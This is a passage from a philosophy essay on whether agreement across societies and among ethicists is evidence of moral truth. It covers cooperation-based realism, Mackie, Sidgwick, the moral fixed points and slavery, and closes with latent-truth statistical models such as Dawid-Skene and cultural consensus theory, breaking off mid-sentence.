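So far this explains why people return favours, but not why they believe they ought to. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) suggest an explanation for this belief. Once human groups became too complicated to settle every question case by case, people came to rely on default ways of behaving and resented anyone who departed from them. People also choose their partners, so a good reputation is valuable, and often the most reliable way to get one is to deserve it. Someone who sincerely believes she ought to return favours doesn't reconsider each time cheating looks profitable, which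 makes her a better partner. This seems plausible, but the sincere belief is useful here because of its effect on other people, and it would be just as useful if it were false.

### Morality as cooperation

Returning favours solves only one of the many problems covered by the theory in Curry's *Morality as Cooperation*, which is also the theory behind the survey of 60 societies. It treats each problem as a *nonzero-sum game*, a situation in which people can gain together or lose together. According to a summary in Big Think, family duties build on kin selection, and group loyalty builds on mutualism, in which individuals do better by acting together than alone.

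Respect for property solves a different problem. Suppose two herders fight over a goat worth 4 to each of them, and the loser suffers an injury equivalent to losing 10. If they are evenly matched, each loses 3 on average. If both instead accept that the goat belongs to whoever had it first, and each is first half the time, each gains 2 on average. Both are better off under the rule, even if they dislike each other and never think about justice.

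The survey supports the theory's prediction that people everywhere approve of such solutions. The theory also allows societies to have different priorities. For example, a society that lives by raiding has more use for bravery than a village of gardeners.

Curry predicts that the solutions humans use "constitute 'morality'". This could mean that people call these solutions moral, or that the solutions really are right. All the evidence for the theory is evidence for the first claim, which ethnographers can check. No survey of opinion can check whether the solutions are right.

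### Mackie's ways of life

Mackie's remark about monogamy illustrates his more general claim that moral codes reflect people's "adherence to and participation in different ways of life", which he used to explain moral differences. Joyce (2018), in *Arguments from moral disagreement to moral skepticism*, treats this as an empirical claim and describes findings that would support it. For example, societies that let a woman have several husbands might turn out to do so because farmland is scarce, and large, complex societies might turn out to be more likely than small ones to enforce fairness towards strangers.

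Mackie's claim that moral codes reflect ways of life can explain agreement as easily as disagreement. Ways of life differ in how much land there is and how often people meet strangers, but all of them include helpless children and neighbours who might cheat. We should therefore expect moral codes to agree about looking after children and repaying debts, and to disagree about how many husbands a woman may have. Explaining both counts in the claim's favour, but it risks explaining too much, because a society's marriage customs are themselves part of its way of life. To test the claim, one would have to first describe the land, the population and the work people do, and then predict the moral code from those.

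Mackie also believed that there are no moral facts, but this does not follow from his explanation. As Joyce points out, the best explanation of moral disagreement doesn't mention wombats either, and that is no reason to deny that wombats exist. Joyce thinks something's failure to explain anything is a reason to disbelieve in it only if we would expect to have found evidence of it by now. If unicorns existed, someone would have found one by now. But when Joyce wrote, he knew of no evidence either way about planets around the star Betelgeuse, and it would have been silly to conclude that there were none. A realist can answer Mackie by saying that moral facts are like those planets, but must then give up the claim that we need moral facts to explain what people agree on. The general common-consent argument depends on that claim.

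### When people mainly want to agree

Joyce has also suggested that people may care more about having a common rule than about which rule it is. Consider a village with two possible rules of inheritance: either the eldest child gets everything or the children get equal shares. Following the same rule as a neighbour is worth 10 to each villager, because it avoids disputes. Everyone also slightly prefers equal shares, which are worth an extra 2 to anyone who follows that rule. If a share *a* of the village follows the eldest-child rule, someone who joins them gains 10*a* on average, while someone who chooses equal shares gains

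$$10(1-a) + 2$$

Once more than 60% of the village follows the eldest-child rule, a villager gains more by following it than by following equal shares. A village that starts at 70% will therefore end up agreeing on the rule unanimously. Everyone then gains 10, but none of them would have chosen this rule over equal shares, under which everyone would have gained 12.

Sterelny and Fraser think that moral norms often work like conventions about what words mean. Speakers need to use words in the same way, but it hardly matters which meanings they share. The pressure to match is stronger in morality, because people judge each other's moral opinions as well as their conduct. In a community that forbids men to talk to women, a man who obeys the rule but sees nothing wrong with breaking it is already suspect. People therefore gain by adopting local moral beliefs "whether those beliefs are true or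 not".

This explains well why people within a society agree, but not why societies agree with each other. If both inheritance rules were equally easy to settle on, twenty isolated villages would all end up with the same one only about one time in half a million. A wish to agree can keep a shared rule in place, but when isolated societies all have the same rule, something else, such as the payoffs in the harvest game, must have made that rule easier to reach or more rewarding than the alternatives.

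### Whether the explanation debunks

If moral facts don't depend at all on what human beings need, social-function explanations are the rivals that realists should worry about most, because the need to cooperate would lead people to the same rules as moral insight would. A realist can still treat agreement as evidence if she has a reason, independent of the agreement, to think that useful rules tend to be true.

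Sterelny and Fraser reject the supposition. They think that moral facts are facts about cooperation and about the conditions and practices that support or undermine it. On their view, a moral truth is a maxim that belongs to a near-optimal set of norms. Such a set would produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough to keep the arrangement stable. No single set is best, because a band of foragers and a city need different norms.

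This form of realism is weaker than one that makes moral truths independent of human needs, because it makes them depend on what people are like and how they live. They still don't depend on anyone's opinion, so a rule that ruins cooperation is bad even if everyone approves of it.

On this view, the norm of reciprocity spreads because it makes cooperation beneficial, which is also roughly what makes it true, so the harvest game no longer debunks it. If the chance of meeting again fell to 20%, the norm would lose its advantage, and people would also tend to stop believing in it. Sterelny and Fraser similarly conjecture that if people could cooperate only with wide support for cruel punishment, our attitude to cruelty would be different.

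They describe three ways in which people come to accept norms that support cooperation:

1. People notice how their behaviour makes others feel. A child who shares gets a pleased reaction and is pleased by it, and our species has a long history of selection for emotions that support cooperation.
2. In a mixed society, people can watch how neighbours with different norms get on, for example whether they have friends to rely on or spend their lives in feuds.
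3. Groups whose norms keep the peace tend to do better than groups whose norms don't, so their norms spread.

None of these is very reliable, and Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication. Their model for this is ancient astronomy. Ancient sailors were badly wrong about what the stars and planets were, but they could recognise them and steer by them. If the length of the day had been related to the seasons in some other way, people would have noticed and adjusted their calendars. By contrast, no feature of the world constrained the details of beliefs about witches. Burning witches did not save any crops, and a persecuted group with "tainted blood" would have served just as well. Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs are more like the astronomy, but mixed with a good deal of superstition and politics.

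On this view, agreement is considerably stronger evidence of moral truth. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of near-universal approval if it belongs in a near-optimal package and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so near-universal approval would raise someone's confidence that the rule is a moral truth from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the view gives at least some reason to expect the two chances of approval to differ.

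The value of agreement among isolated societies as evidence also depends on whether moral facts are about meeting human needs. If moral facts have nothing to do with human needs, agreement that comes from a need all societies share is nearly worthless as evidence. But if they are about meeting that need, each isolated society that keeps the shared rule has in effect tested it and found that the society could live with it. Agreement among such societies is then better evidence than agreement within one of them, where people may only be matching their neighbours.

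### Arvan on enlightened self-interest

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, holds that moral facts are facts about what it is rational for people to do as a means to their own ends, including the ends they have because they care about others. Cofnas argues that liberal values spread as people pursued their interests and came to sympathise with one another. Arvan accepts that this explanation defeats Huemer's argument for moral facts that are independent of human attitudes. But if moral facts are facts about rational self-interest, people who followed their interests towards liberal values were following moral facts.

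Arvan cites several theories of how self-interest might lead people to shared moral beliefs. David Gauthier starts from scarcity. Markets produce more of what people want but also cause harm such as pollution, so rational people will want an agreement about who bears that harm, and others will freely accept only a fair one. Arvan's own theory starts from people's uncertainty about their future. Someone who lies or steals may get away with it, but such acts so often end in disaster that a prudent person learns to avoid them. In Peter Vanderschraaf's models, people learn from experience how to bargain and tend to settle on nearly equal divisions.

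Arvan argues that these theories make testable predictions about how societies become liberal, so the historical record could confirm one of them, much as observations of falling bodies confirm a theory of gravity. The record could confirm the theory's psychology, but it's much less clear that it could confirm the claim about what morality is. Cofnas and Arvan expect exactly the same history, in which oppressed people demand better treatment and make those who refuse worse off. They disagree about whether to call the outcome a discovery of moral truth, and no fact about how it came about supports either view.

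Powerful people are a problem for the theory itself. Slavery may have harmed the long-term interests of slaveholding societies, but many slaveholders lived comfortably on it until they died. Arvan admits that kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems over their whole lives, and says this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances. Most people would reject a theory that leaves this question open, since the rule against slavery most needs to apply to slaveholders.

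Parental duty raises the same problem. Most parents love their children, so caring for them serves the parents' own ends. But the theory seems to imply that parents have no duty to care for a newborn if they feel nothing for it and their neighbours would not punish neglect.

Arvan's view counts as realism on some definitions but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes a minimal realism, on which some moral judgements are true, from a robust realism, on which they are also objective. Arvan's moral facts depend on people's ends, so his view is realist only in the minimal sense. On his view, agreement could be a sign of moral truth without supporting moral realism as most of its defenders understand it.

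### Stable rules that are unjust

Sterelny and Fraser concede that a rule can bring order to a society by keeping some of its members down. They expect that some widespread norms serve exploitation and exist because of differences in power and wealth. They also suspect that moral beliefs tracked the truth better among fairly equal bands of foragers than in the first states, where elites had more control over opinion.

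The theory of morality as cooperation also has trouble with unequal power. According to *Universal moral rules derived from types of cooperation*, a set of notes on Curry and colleagues' work, the theory's rule is to divide a disputed resource in proportion to the parties' bargaining power. Suppose a landowner and a labourer can produce 12 sacks of grain together. Without a deal, the landowner would still have 6 and the labourer would have none. A standard solution is to give each what they would have had anyway and split the remaining 6 equally, so the landowner gets 9 sacks and the labourer 3. Both gain, so the deal solves a problem of cooperation, but the labourer could reasonably ask what makes it fair.

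Sterelny and Fraser can reply that their moral truths require gains to be "appropriately distributed", but this helps only if we know what "appropriately" means. If it means fairly, they have used a moral idea to say what moral facts are. If it means only widely enough to keep people cooperating, then a regime with good police doesn't need to spread the gains as widely as one without. They think fairness usually matters for stability, because people who get a bad deal have little reason to keep it. That is often true, but unfair institutions can also last, as slavery did for thousands of years.

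The approval of deference in many societies is therefore difficult to interpret. Respect for superiors may help groups settle disputes without violence. But superiors would also teach everyone to approve of it, and nearly every state has had superiors. Finding the same rule in another society adds little evidence, even on Sterelny and Fraser's view, because the same imbalance of power could have produced it there too.

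Some norms help a group exploit outsiders. Loyalty in war helps a group's members cooperate, but the better they cooperate, the worse it may be for their neighbours. The societies in the surveys mostly did not agree on norms that cover both groups, although one could argue that such norms would be best, since both groups would gain from peace. Their agreement would therefore be evidence for the rules that serve each group separately.

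### Whether this is still morality

Even a fair and stable rule might be useful without being morally right. Sterelny and Fraser discuss a norm of taking pleasure in the pain of people who deserve punishment. They allow that it might belong in an optimal package if it encouraged people to punish bullies and cheats. Someone who thinks it is wrong to enjoy another person's pain, however useful, will not accept that this makes the norm right. The view also has difficulty with people who can never contribute anything, such as someone with a severe and permanent disability. Many people think we would owe such a person care even if neglecting them did not damage cooperation among the rest of us.

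The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Morality and evolution 2* accepts that cooperation benefits social animals but asks why this is a *moral* point. People who say that murder is wrong don't usually mean that banning it serves some other end. Mackie made the same complaint about naturalism in general, that moral judgements "seem to say more than this". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-realism vs. Realism*, he thought that a moral fact would have to give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted. Harman thought that reasons based on a person's own aims were enough.

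Naturalists usually answer that people can talk about something without knowing what it is. People talked about water long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Joyce notes that once we accept that water is H₂O, an explanation of rust in terms of water doesn't compete with one in terms of H₂O. In the same way, "people accepted the rule because it made cooperation work" and "people accepted the rule because it was true" could be the same explanation in different words.

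The comparison with water shows that such an identity is possible, but chemists had evidence for theirs because they could split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Sterelny and Fraser regard water as a misleading model, because moral facts aren't made of facts about cooperation. They also concede that if the ordinary idea of a moral norm includes an overriding reason to obey it regardless of what one wants, there may be no moral facts in that sense, only something similar. The dispute with Mackie is then partly about how similar something must be to the ordinary idea to count as "moral".

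Moral agreement can't settle the dispute between debunkers and naturalists, because both expect people to agree about the same rules for the same reasons. So the general common-consent argument achieves little even if naturalism is true. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths would first have to accept that facts about cooperation are moral facts, and then she would no longer need the argument. Naturalism gives much more support to the argument about particular claims, such as claims about parental duty. The table gives the result for each account of moral facts.

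| What moral facts are | What approval of a rule in many societies is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Facts that don't depend on human needs | The rule is useful or easy to maintain. This supports its truth only if there is a separate reason to think that useful rules are true |
| Facts about what supports stable, fair cooperation (Sterelny and Fraser) | The rule is true, unless the powerful would have imposed it anyway |
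| Requirements of enlightened self-interest (Arvan) | Following the rule pays for most people in the long run, and for them it is a real requirement |
| There are none (Mackie) | The societies have similar needs or ways of life |

Parental duty is a good candidate for a moral truth on Sterelny and Fraser's account. A society that neglected its children would soon have nobody left to cooperate, so almost any near-optimal package of rules would include some rule requiring parents to care for them. But this reason doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If moral facts are about cooperation, we can investigate them directly, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom did when she identified general conditions that make collective action problems easier to solve. If such research showed that a popular rule regularly led to feuds, the rule's popularity would be a poor reason to keep believing it.

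## Which particular moral claims agreement can support

If there are moral truths, whether or not they are facts about cooperation, we might use agreement to choose between rival claims, such as the claims that eating animals is permissible and that it is wrong. The fact that most people think it is permissible is evidence for that view only if they would be less likely to think so if eating animals were wrong. We can't take this for granted, since whole societies once accepted slavery even though it was wrong.

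### Sidgwick's negative condition

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick looked for self-evident moral principles, which a person can see are true just by understanding them. He set four conditions for relying on one. Its terms must be clear. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, because people easily mistake a strong feeling or a familiar opinion for an insight. It must be consistent with the other principles that seem self-evident. And no equally good judge should deny it. If someone does, and we have no more reason to suspect a mistake in their thinking than in our own, Sidgwick thought we should become neutral about the principle for now.

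Sidgwick did not think agreement could prove a principle. He noted that people have often treated general consent as sufficient evidence for their most important beliefs, and that most people have little else to go on. But someone who accepts a claim only because others do hasn't seen for himself that it is true. He therefore called the absence of disagreement a "negative condition", which a principle must meet, along with the other three conditions, to be certain.

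Dissent can lower confidence in a moral principle a lot even when agreement would barely raise it, as in the calculations about moral realism. Suppose a person is 80% confident in a principle after reflection, and there is a 95% chance that all other competent judges would accept it if it were true and an 80% chance that they would if it were false, because they share many of the same instincts and much of the same education. Finding no dissent then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the person's confidence only to 83%. Finding dissent has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and lowers their confidence to 50%, which is the neutrality Sidgwick recommended.

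Sidgwick thought that the moral rules of common sense mostly fail his conditions. Nearly everyone agrees that we should keep our promises, but not on whether a promise still binds us when circumstances have changed completely and the person we made it to has died and can't release us. Nearly everyone also approves of gratitude, but common sense doesn't tell us whether to measure what we owe by the size of the benefit or by the effort the giver made. Once a rule is precise enough to answer such questions, people stop agreeing about it.

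Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, considers this unfair. W. D. Ross later understood such rules as duties that hold *other things equal*. If you have promised to meet a friend but could help accident victims instead, the promise still counts, though the duty to help outweighs it, and you may owe your friend some compensation afterwards. The two duties conflict without contradicting each other, so nobody has to build every exception into the rule. Hurka adds that Sidgwick derived his view that only results matter from principles that earn wide agreement only if we read them in this weaker way. They are then too weak to support his conclusion.

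Agreement seems better able to support the claim that something counts morally than a claim about how much it counts, but many moral disputes are about how much something counts.

### Claims that seem too certain to doubt

Some claims look secure even by Sidgwick's standards. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, list several, including that it is wrong, other things equal, to slaughter a fellow person for recreation or to humiliate others simply for pleasure. They argue that any moral system for creatures like us, in a world like ours, must include these *moral fixed points* because they are conceptual truths. On this view, the concept "wrong" applies by its nature to recreational slaughter, and anyone who denies that such slaughter is wrong has not fully grasped the concept.

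Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that people have endorsed the fixed points almost universally, across times and cultures. They use this to answer critics who cite moral disagreement, but it isn't what makes the fixed points true. Agreement could still be evidence for them, because the way people use a word is good evidence of what it means. If every competent speaker refuses to call a married man a bachelor, bachelors are probably unmarried by definition. Similarly, a universal refusal to call recreational slaughter permissible would be some evidence that the fixed points are part of what we mean by morality. It would not show why anyone should care about morality, a question Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave for another occasion.

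However, defenders of moral fixed points can't treat agreement among competent judges as independent evidence, because they count rejecting a fixed point as a sign of incompetence. In *Further on the criteria of truth and error*, reprinted in a 2000 collection, Sidgwick says that a philosopher can dismiss a dissenter only by proving independently that the dissenter is a worse judge. Error theorists such as Mackie reject the fixed points along with every other positive moral claim, yet they seem to understand moral words perfectly well. In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) argue that error theorists are not conceptually deficient.

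Agreement on the fixed points also depends heavily on words such as "simply" and "just because". One fixed point is that it is wrong to impose severe burdens on others simply because of their physical appearance. Many slaveholders in the American South could have agreed, since they claimed to have other reasons, such as that slaves were less intelligent or were better off with a master. These qualifiers exclude the justifications that people disagree about, so the agreement that remains is real but would not have led slaveholders to free anyone.

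Another defence of very certain moral claims goes back to G. E. Moore, an English philosopher who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, gives a moral version:

1. If it is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides, there is at least one moral truth.
2. It is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides.
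3. So there is at least one moral truth.

An error theorist will say the second premise assumes what is in dispute. Sampson replies by comparing the plausibility of each side's premises. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, because a moving thing would have to complete an infinite number of tasks. Most people can't say where his argument goes wrong, but they are right to be more confident that cars move than that his premises are true. Sampson thinks the wrongness of burning someone for light is likewise far more plausible than the abstract claims about moral facts that error theorists rely on.

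Agreement plays almost no part in this argument. Sampson thinks the second premise is good because it *deserves* confidence, not because people are confident about it. He allows that someone with reason to think she is generally reliable can treat her own confidence as a little evidence. She could presumably extend this to other people's confidence, but it would still be a minor part of the case.

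The method is risky without some way to tell deserved confidence from undeserved confidence. A Roman landowner could have told a critic of slavery that he was far more certain of his right to own slaves than of any premise about natural equality. Sampson could answer that the landowner's confidence was undeserved. That seems correct, but our reasons for thinking so include arguments that the landowner would have found less plausible than his own view.

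### Majorities among ethicists

Moral philosophers are an obvious group to ask if we want to know what competent judges think. In one recent survey, 364 philosophers, most of them ethicists, gave their views on disputed moral and legal questions. They had responded to notices on philosophy websites, so they were not a random sample. A second survey went to 136 ethicists at randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

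On most of the roughly 100 questions, one answer had a clear majority. In the first survey, 85% of the specialists on punishment thought capital punishment should be illegal. Of all respondents with an opinion, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, but only 51% thought so for the third. In the second survey, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. In both surveys, respondents were split over which general moral theory is correct. In a larger survey of philosophers from 2020, 75.1% thought capital punishment impermissible and 81.7% thought abortion sometimes permissible, according to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*.

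These majorities would be better evidence if the ethicists had reached their views independently. In the two recent surveys, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. Someone who trusts the majorities can reply that philosophers with rival theories reached the same verdicts, and that conservatives often agreed with liberals. In the first survey, 80% of conservatives favoured background checks for all gun sales, but only 11% thought first-trimester abortion should be legal, compared with 91% of all respondents. On abortion, at least, politics predicts an ethicist's opinion very well. The second survey is little help on this question because it included only about four conservatives.

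*Bioethicists Today*, a survey of bioethicists in the United States, raises a similar doubt. Bioethicists were more likely than the public to think abortion is permissible, and less likely to think it is permissible to compensate organ donors. They were also less diverse than the general population, and even than people in other academic disciplines. Their opinions might differ from the public's because they have thought carefully about these questions, or because of the kind of people who become bioethicists.

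In a paper on Sidgwick, Roger Crisp suggests that we have only a little ethical knowledge on which most people converge. The best candidates for such knowledge in these surveys are the claims that no ethicist rejected. Everyone in the second survey agreed that it is immoral to keep people as slaves, to kill them for their religious beliefs, or to make children do dangerous work.

### Slavery and whose opinions counted

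Most people today think slavery is wrong, but a survey of educated Greeks in Aristotle's time would probably have found a large majority who thought it was acceptable. At least one of these majorities is badly wrong, and we can't tell which from their size.

Sidgwick pointed out that when thinkers from different eras disagree, it is usually unclear whether the earlier thinker would have kept his view after hearing the later arguments. This is a good reason to give the modern consensus more weight. Modern philosophers know Aristotle's defence of slavery and still reject it, whereas he never heard most of their objections. But this extra weight comes from the arguments people have considered, not from how many people agree.

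Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries thought slavery unjust because it was contrary to nature and rested on force. An argument from the opinion of nearly everyone would only have reassured him, but under Sidgwick's negative condition he should not have been certain of his view unless he could show independently that these critics were worse judges.

The ancient consensus was also smaller than it looks, because most of what we know about ancient opinion comes from free men. Suppose a third of a population are slaves, and 95% of the free people but only 10% of the slaves think slavery permissible. Then only two-thirds of the population think so. These figures are invented, since nobody surveyed the slaves. The true share of slaves who thought slavery permissible may have been higher than 10%, because a person can hate being a slave without objecting to slavery, and many freed slaves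 in Rome went on to own slaves.

Sidgwick's method doesn't guard against this mistake. When he appealed to the common sense of humankind, he asked each reader to consult "the body of persons on whose moral judgment he is prepared to rely". A slaveholder who thought slaves incapable of moral judgement would have left them out in good faith.

Self-interest makes the omission worse. Like the rich people in Enoch's example of famine relief, slaveholders who changed their minds would have had to give up property or think badly of themselves. Slaves had an interest in the opposite conclusion, so their opinions weren't impartial either. But agreement between masters and slaves would have been much harder to explain by self-interest than agreement among masters.

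A defender of common consent can say that slavery is no counterexample, because no real consensus ever included the slaves. This reply is fair, but it commits her to checking whether other apparent agreements include the people who are worse off under them. Nobody can check this for most of the societies in the ethnographic surveys, because ethnographers tended to describe each society as if it had one opinion.

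### Discounting some intuitions and keeping others

Self-interest can explain why masters approved of slavery without casting doubt on the views of people who condemned it. Philosophers call such arguments *selective debunking*, because they discredit some moral beliefs but not others. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have used selective debunking on the trolley cases. Greene scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when they considered harming someone in an up-close, personal way, as in Footbridge. He and Singer suggest that natural selection gave people a strong aversion to face-to-face violence. It could not have given them an aversion to diverting trolleys, which didn't exist then. Singer concludes that we should ignore our reluctance to push the man and rely on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

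But the judgement he keeps also has an evolutionary explanation. Groups that tried to lose fewer members would have done better than groups that didn't care, and few beliefs can have been more useful to our ancestors than the belief that pain and death are bad. If an intuition's usefulness discredits it, these judgements are discredited as much as the reluctance to push.

Singer can answer that he mainly wants to keep impartiality, the idea that a stranger's life matters as much as a relative's. Selection would hardly have favoured that idea. This is a better answer, but impartiality implies only that everyone's death is equally bad. To conclude that we should save the five, Singer also needs the belief that death is bad, which is useful for survival.

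Agreement also gives little support to the view that remains. The respondents from 42 countries split almost evenly on pushing the man. Nearly everyone would accept that five deaths are worse than one, other things equal, but far fewer accept that this settles what to do. Hurka found the same gap between the weak and strong forms of Sidgwick's principles.

A fairer method would examine both sides of a dispute and ask whether the debunking explanation fits a belief better than it fits the denial. Every moral belief has causes, so finding a belief's causes doesn't discredit it. The debunking explanation fits approval of slavery better than condemnation, because masters profited from approving of slavery, while many abolitionists had little to gain by condemning it. The result is much less clear for Footbridge.

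### Three popular claims compared

The table compares three claims that a large majority of people accept, at least in some form.

| | Gratuitous cruelty is wrong | One's own group comes first | Eating animals is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do those who lose by the claim accept it? | Mostly. Even cruel people tend to offer excuses | Outsiders often accept mild favouritism, but not being robbed or attacked | Animals can't accept or reject it |
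| Does it survive reflection? | Yes | Partly. Duties to family survive better than indifference to outsiders | Doubtful for factory-farmed meat, less so for other meat |
| Did it arise separately? | Probably, though from shared emotions | Probably, though from shared instincts and needs | Probably, though from a shared appetite. Some traditions reject it |
| Does a debunking explanation fit it better than its denial? | Somewhat, but hardly anyone defends the denial | Yes | Yes |

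Agreement best supports the claim that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. Over 97% of the ethicists in the smaller survey thought it immoral to use torture even as a punishment, which is harder to condemn than cruelty for no reason. Sympathy and fear of retaliation would lead people to condemn cruelty to members of their own group whether or not it was wrong, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. But hardly anyone has a considered argument that gratuitous cruelty is acceptable. Like the fixed points, the claim is safe partly because "gratuitous" rules out every excuse. Agreement gives much less support to the view that a particular flogging was wrong if the people who ordered it thought it necessary.

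Agreement supports mild versions of the claim that one's own group comes first much better than strong ones. If the claim is only that parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, the stranger will probably agree, because he does the same for his. If it is that a group may seize its neighbours' land, the neighbours will object, even if they would happily do it themselves. But kin selection and the benefits of cooperating with neighbours would lead people to accept the mild version whether or not it were true, while concern for outsiders usually requires some sacrifice. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that people widely favour giving priority to family. They don't include this among their examples of fixed points, but they do include the claim that other people's interests are sometimes morally weightier than our own.

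The permissibility of eating animals has the most impressive agreement figure but the weakest support. According to Pew Research Center, 96% of American adults in 2025 said that eating meat was morally acceptable or not a moral issue. But most of the ethicists in the two recent surveys thought it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, though their answers were very different for humanely raised meat. The Pew question didn't distinguish between the two, but most meat sold in the United States comes from factory farms, so the ethicists and the public seem to disagree about ordinary American meals.

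People in almost every society have eaten meat, mostly without learning from each other that it was permissible. But they all had the same reason to want it to be permissible, since they would have to change their diet or live with guilt if they came to think it wrong. Jains and many Buddhists and Hindus have long rejected meat on moral grounds, as did the followers of Pythagoras in ancient Greece. Sympathy for creatures whose cries resemble a child's might help explain their view, but that view required them to give up a food that most people enjoy.

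Researchers could in principle have asked enslaved people whether slavery was wrong, but they cannot ask animals whether it is wrong to eat them. A pig's struggle to escape is evidence that it is frightened or in pain, but not that it holds a moral opinion. Even unanimous human agreement would come entirely from the side that benefits. The 96% therefore adds very little, and whether eating animals is permissible depends on arguments about their suffering and interests.

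## What a learning system may infer from agreement in a population

A computer program that learns moral views from people's survey answers may have less information than a philosopher reading the same survey. The philosopher can ask why people think eating meat is permissible, while the program may get only a table of who answered what. Statisticians have good methods for recovering a hidden correct answer from such a table, and researchers now use them on moral judgements. But these methods assume that there is a correct answer, so they can't provide evidence that there is one.

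### Guessing the answers while grading the raters

A *latent-truth model* treats people's answers as noisy reports of a correct answer that nobody has recorded. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate how often different observers make mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response isn't available. If we knew the right answers, we could count each observer's mistakes. If we knew how reliable the observers were, we could work out the right answers. The method starts without either and goes back and forth:

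1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against those guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters with better scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose five people answer ten yes-or-no questions. On the first nine, Anna and Ben always side with the majority, while Carl, Dina and Eva are each the lone dissenter on three questions. On the tenth, Anna and Ben say yes and the other three say no.

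By majority vote, the answer to the tenth question is no. Scored against the majority, Anna and Ben are right nine times out of ten and the others seven times out of ten. If those are their real success rates, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the tenth answer is yes are

$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.3^3}{0.1^2 \times 0.7^3} \approx 6.4$$

The top line is the probability that Anna and Ben are right and the other three are wrong, and the bottom line is the probability of the reverse. The answer is now 86% likely to be yes, although most people said no. Scoring everyone again with the new answers raises Anna's and Ben's scores to about 98% and lowers the others' to about 61%. The probability of yes then rises above 99%.

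The full method also gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, which allows for bias. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which two of three raters choose category 1, but the probability that category 1 is correct is only 11%, because category 1 is rare and the two raters who chose it often do so by mistake. The method ignores anyone who would give the same answers whatever the truth was.

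However, a second solution makes the table of answers exactly as probable. In it, all ten estimated answers are reversed, Anna and Ben are right 2% of the time, and the others are right 39% of the time. The method finds the first solution because it starts from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that people are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly note that if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers, the method "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

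### Renaming the hidden answer

Even if we assume that people are mostly right, we still need to know what they are right about. For each question, the method calculates the probability of the answers by adding up the possibilities for a hidden variable *z*:

$$P(\text{answers}) = \sum_{z} P(z)\prod_{j} P(y_j \mid z)$$

Here *y* with the subscript *j* is rater *j*'s answer. The formula is the same whatever *z* represents. If *z* is the moral truth, the example shows that the right answer to the tenth question is almost certainly yes. If *z* is what people in this community are disposed to approve of, the example shows that they are disposed to say yes, and that Carl, Dina and Eva are less typical of their community than Anna and Ben. Both readings give the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it would still be 1 with ten million raters.

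This can happen with ordinary facts too. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of short videos labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used Dawid and Skene's method to choose the labels. Suppose a person looks bored when she is concentrating. The raters would all label her as bored, and the method would assign that label a probability near 1, because the hidden variable it had found was whether she *looked* bored. We could find out whether she was bored by asking her, but we have no comparable check for morality that realists and anti-realists would both accept.

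One could include both variables and let people's dispositions depend partly on the truth, but the answers alone wouldn't show how strong that dependence is. Suppose a program finds that people are disposed to accept 70% of the claims on a long list. The table gives five hypotheses that would explain this finding.

| Hypothesis | Share of claims that are true | Chance that people are disposed to accept a true claim | Chance that they are disposed to accept a false claim | Chance that a claim they are disposed to accept is true |
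|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect moral insight | 70% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Some insight | 50% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| A disposition unrelated to truth | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| A disposition that misleads | 50% | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| No true claims, as Mackie would say | 0% | Does not apply | 70% | 0% |

Any given set of answers is equally probable under all five hypotheses. Asking more people therefore gives the program more evidence about what people are disposed to accept, but it doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses.

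More elaborate data of the same kind doesn't help either. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) also uses people's predictions of what others will say, which could show that an unpopular answer comes from people who know something the rest don't. But we could relabel the hidden variable here too, as the community's disposition, and "knowing something" would then mean knowing that disposition unusually well.

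The result applies only to answers. A language model, a program trained on a huge amount of human writing to produce text, also takes in arguments, histories and debunking explanations. These can favour one row of the table over another, just as they can for a human reader. But then the support comes mainly from this material, and the number of people who agree adds little.

### A culture's own answer key

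Anthropologists use a very similar method for a question it can answer. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed *cultural consensus theory* in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for ethnographers who know neither the right answers nor which informants to trust. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the problem to grading a test while working out its answer key.

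Romney and his colleagues describe a study in which James Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the kind of manioc each plant was. The informants who agreed most with the others were also the most consistent in their own answers when he asked them again. Boster concluded that agreement was a sign of knowledge, and that women knew more about manioc than men.

The theory estimates knowledge from how often informants match. Suppose two informants each know the answers to 70% of a set of true-or-false questions and guess the rest. They both know the answer 49% of the time, and then they always match. The other 51% of the time, at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. So they should match on

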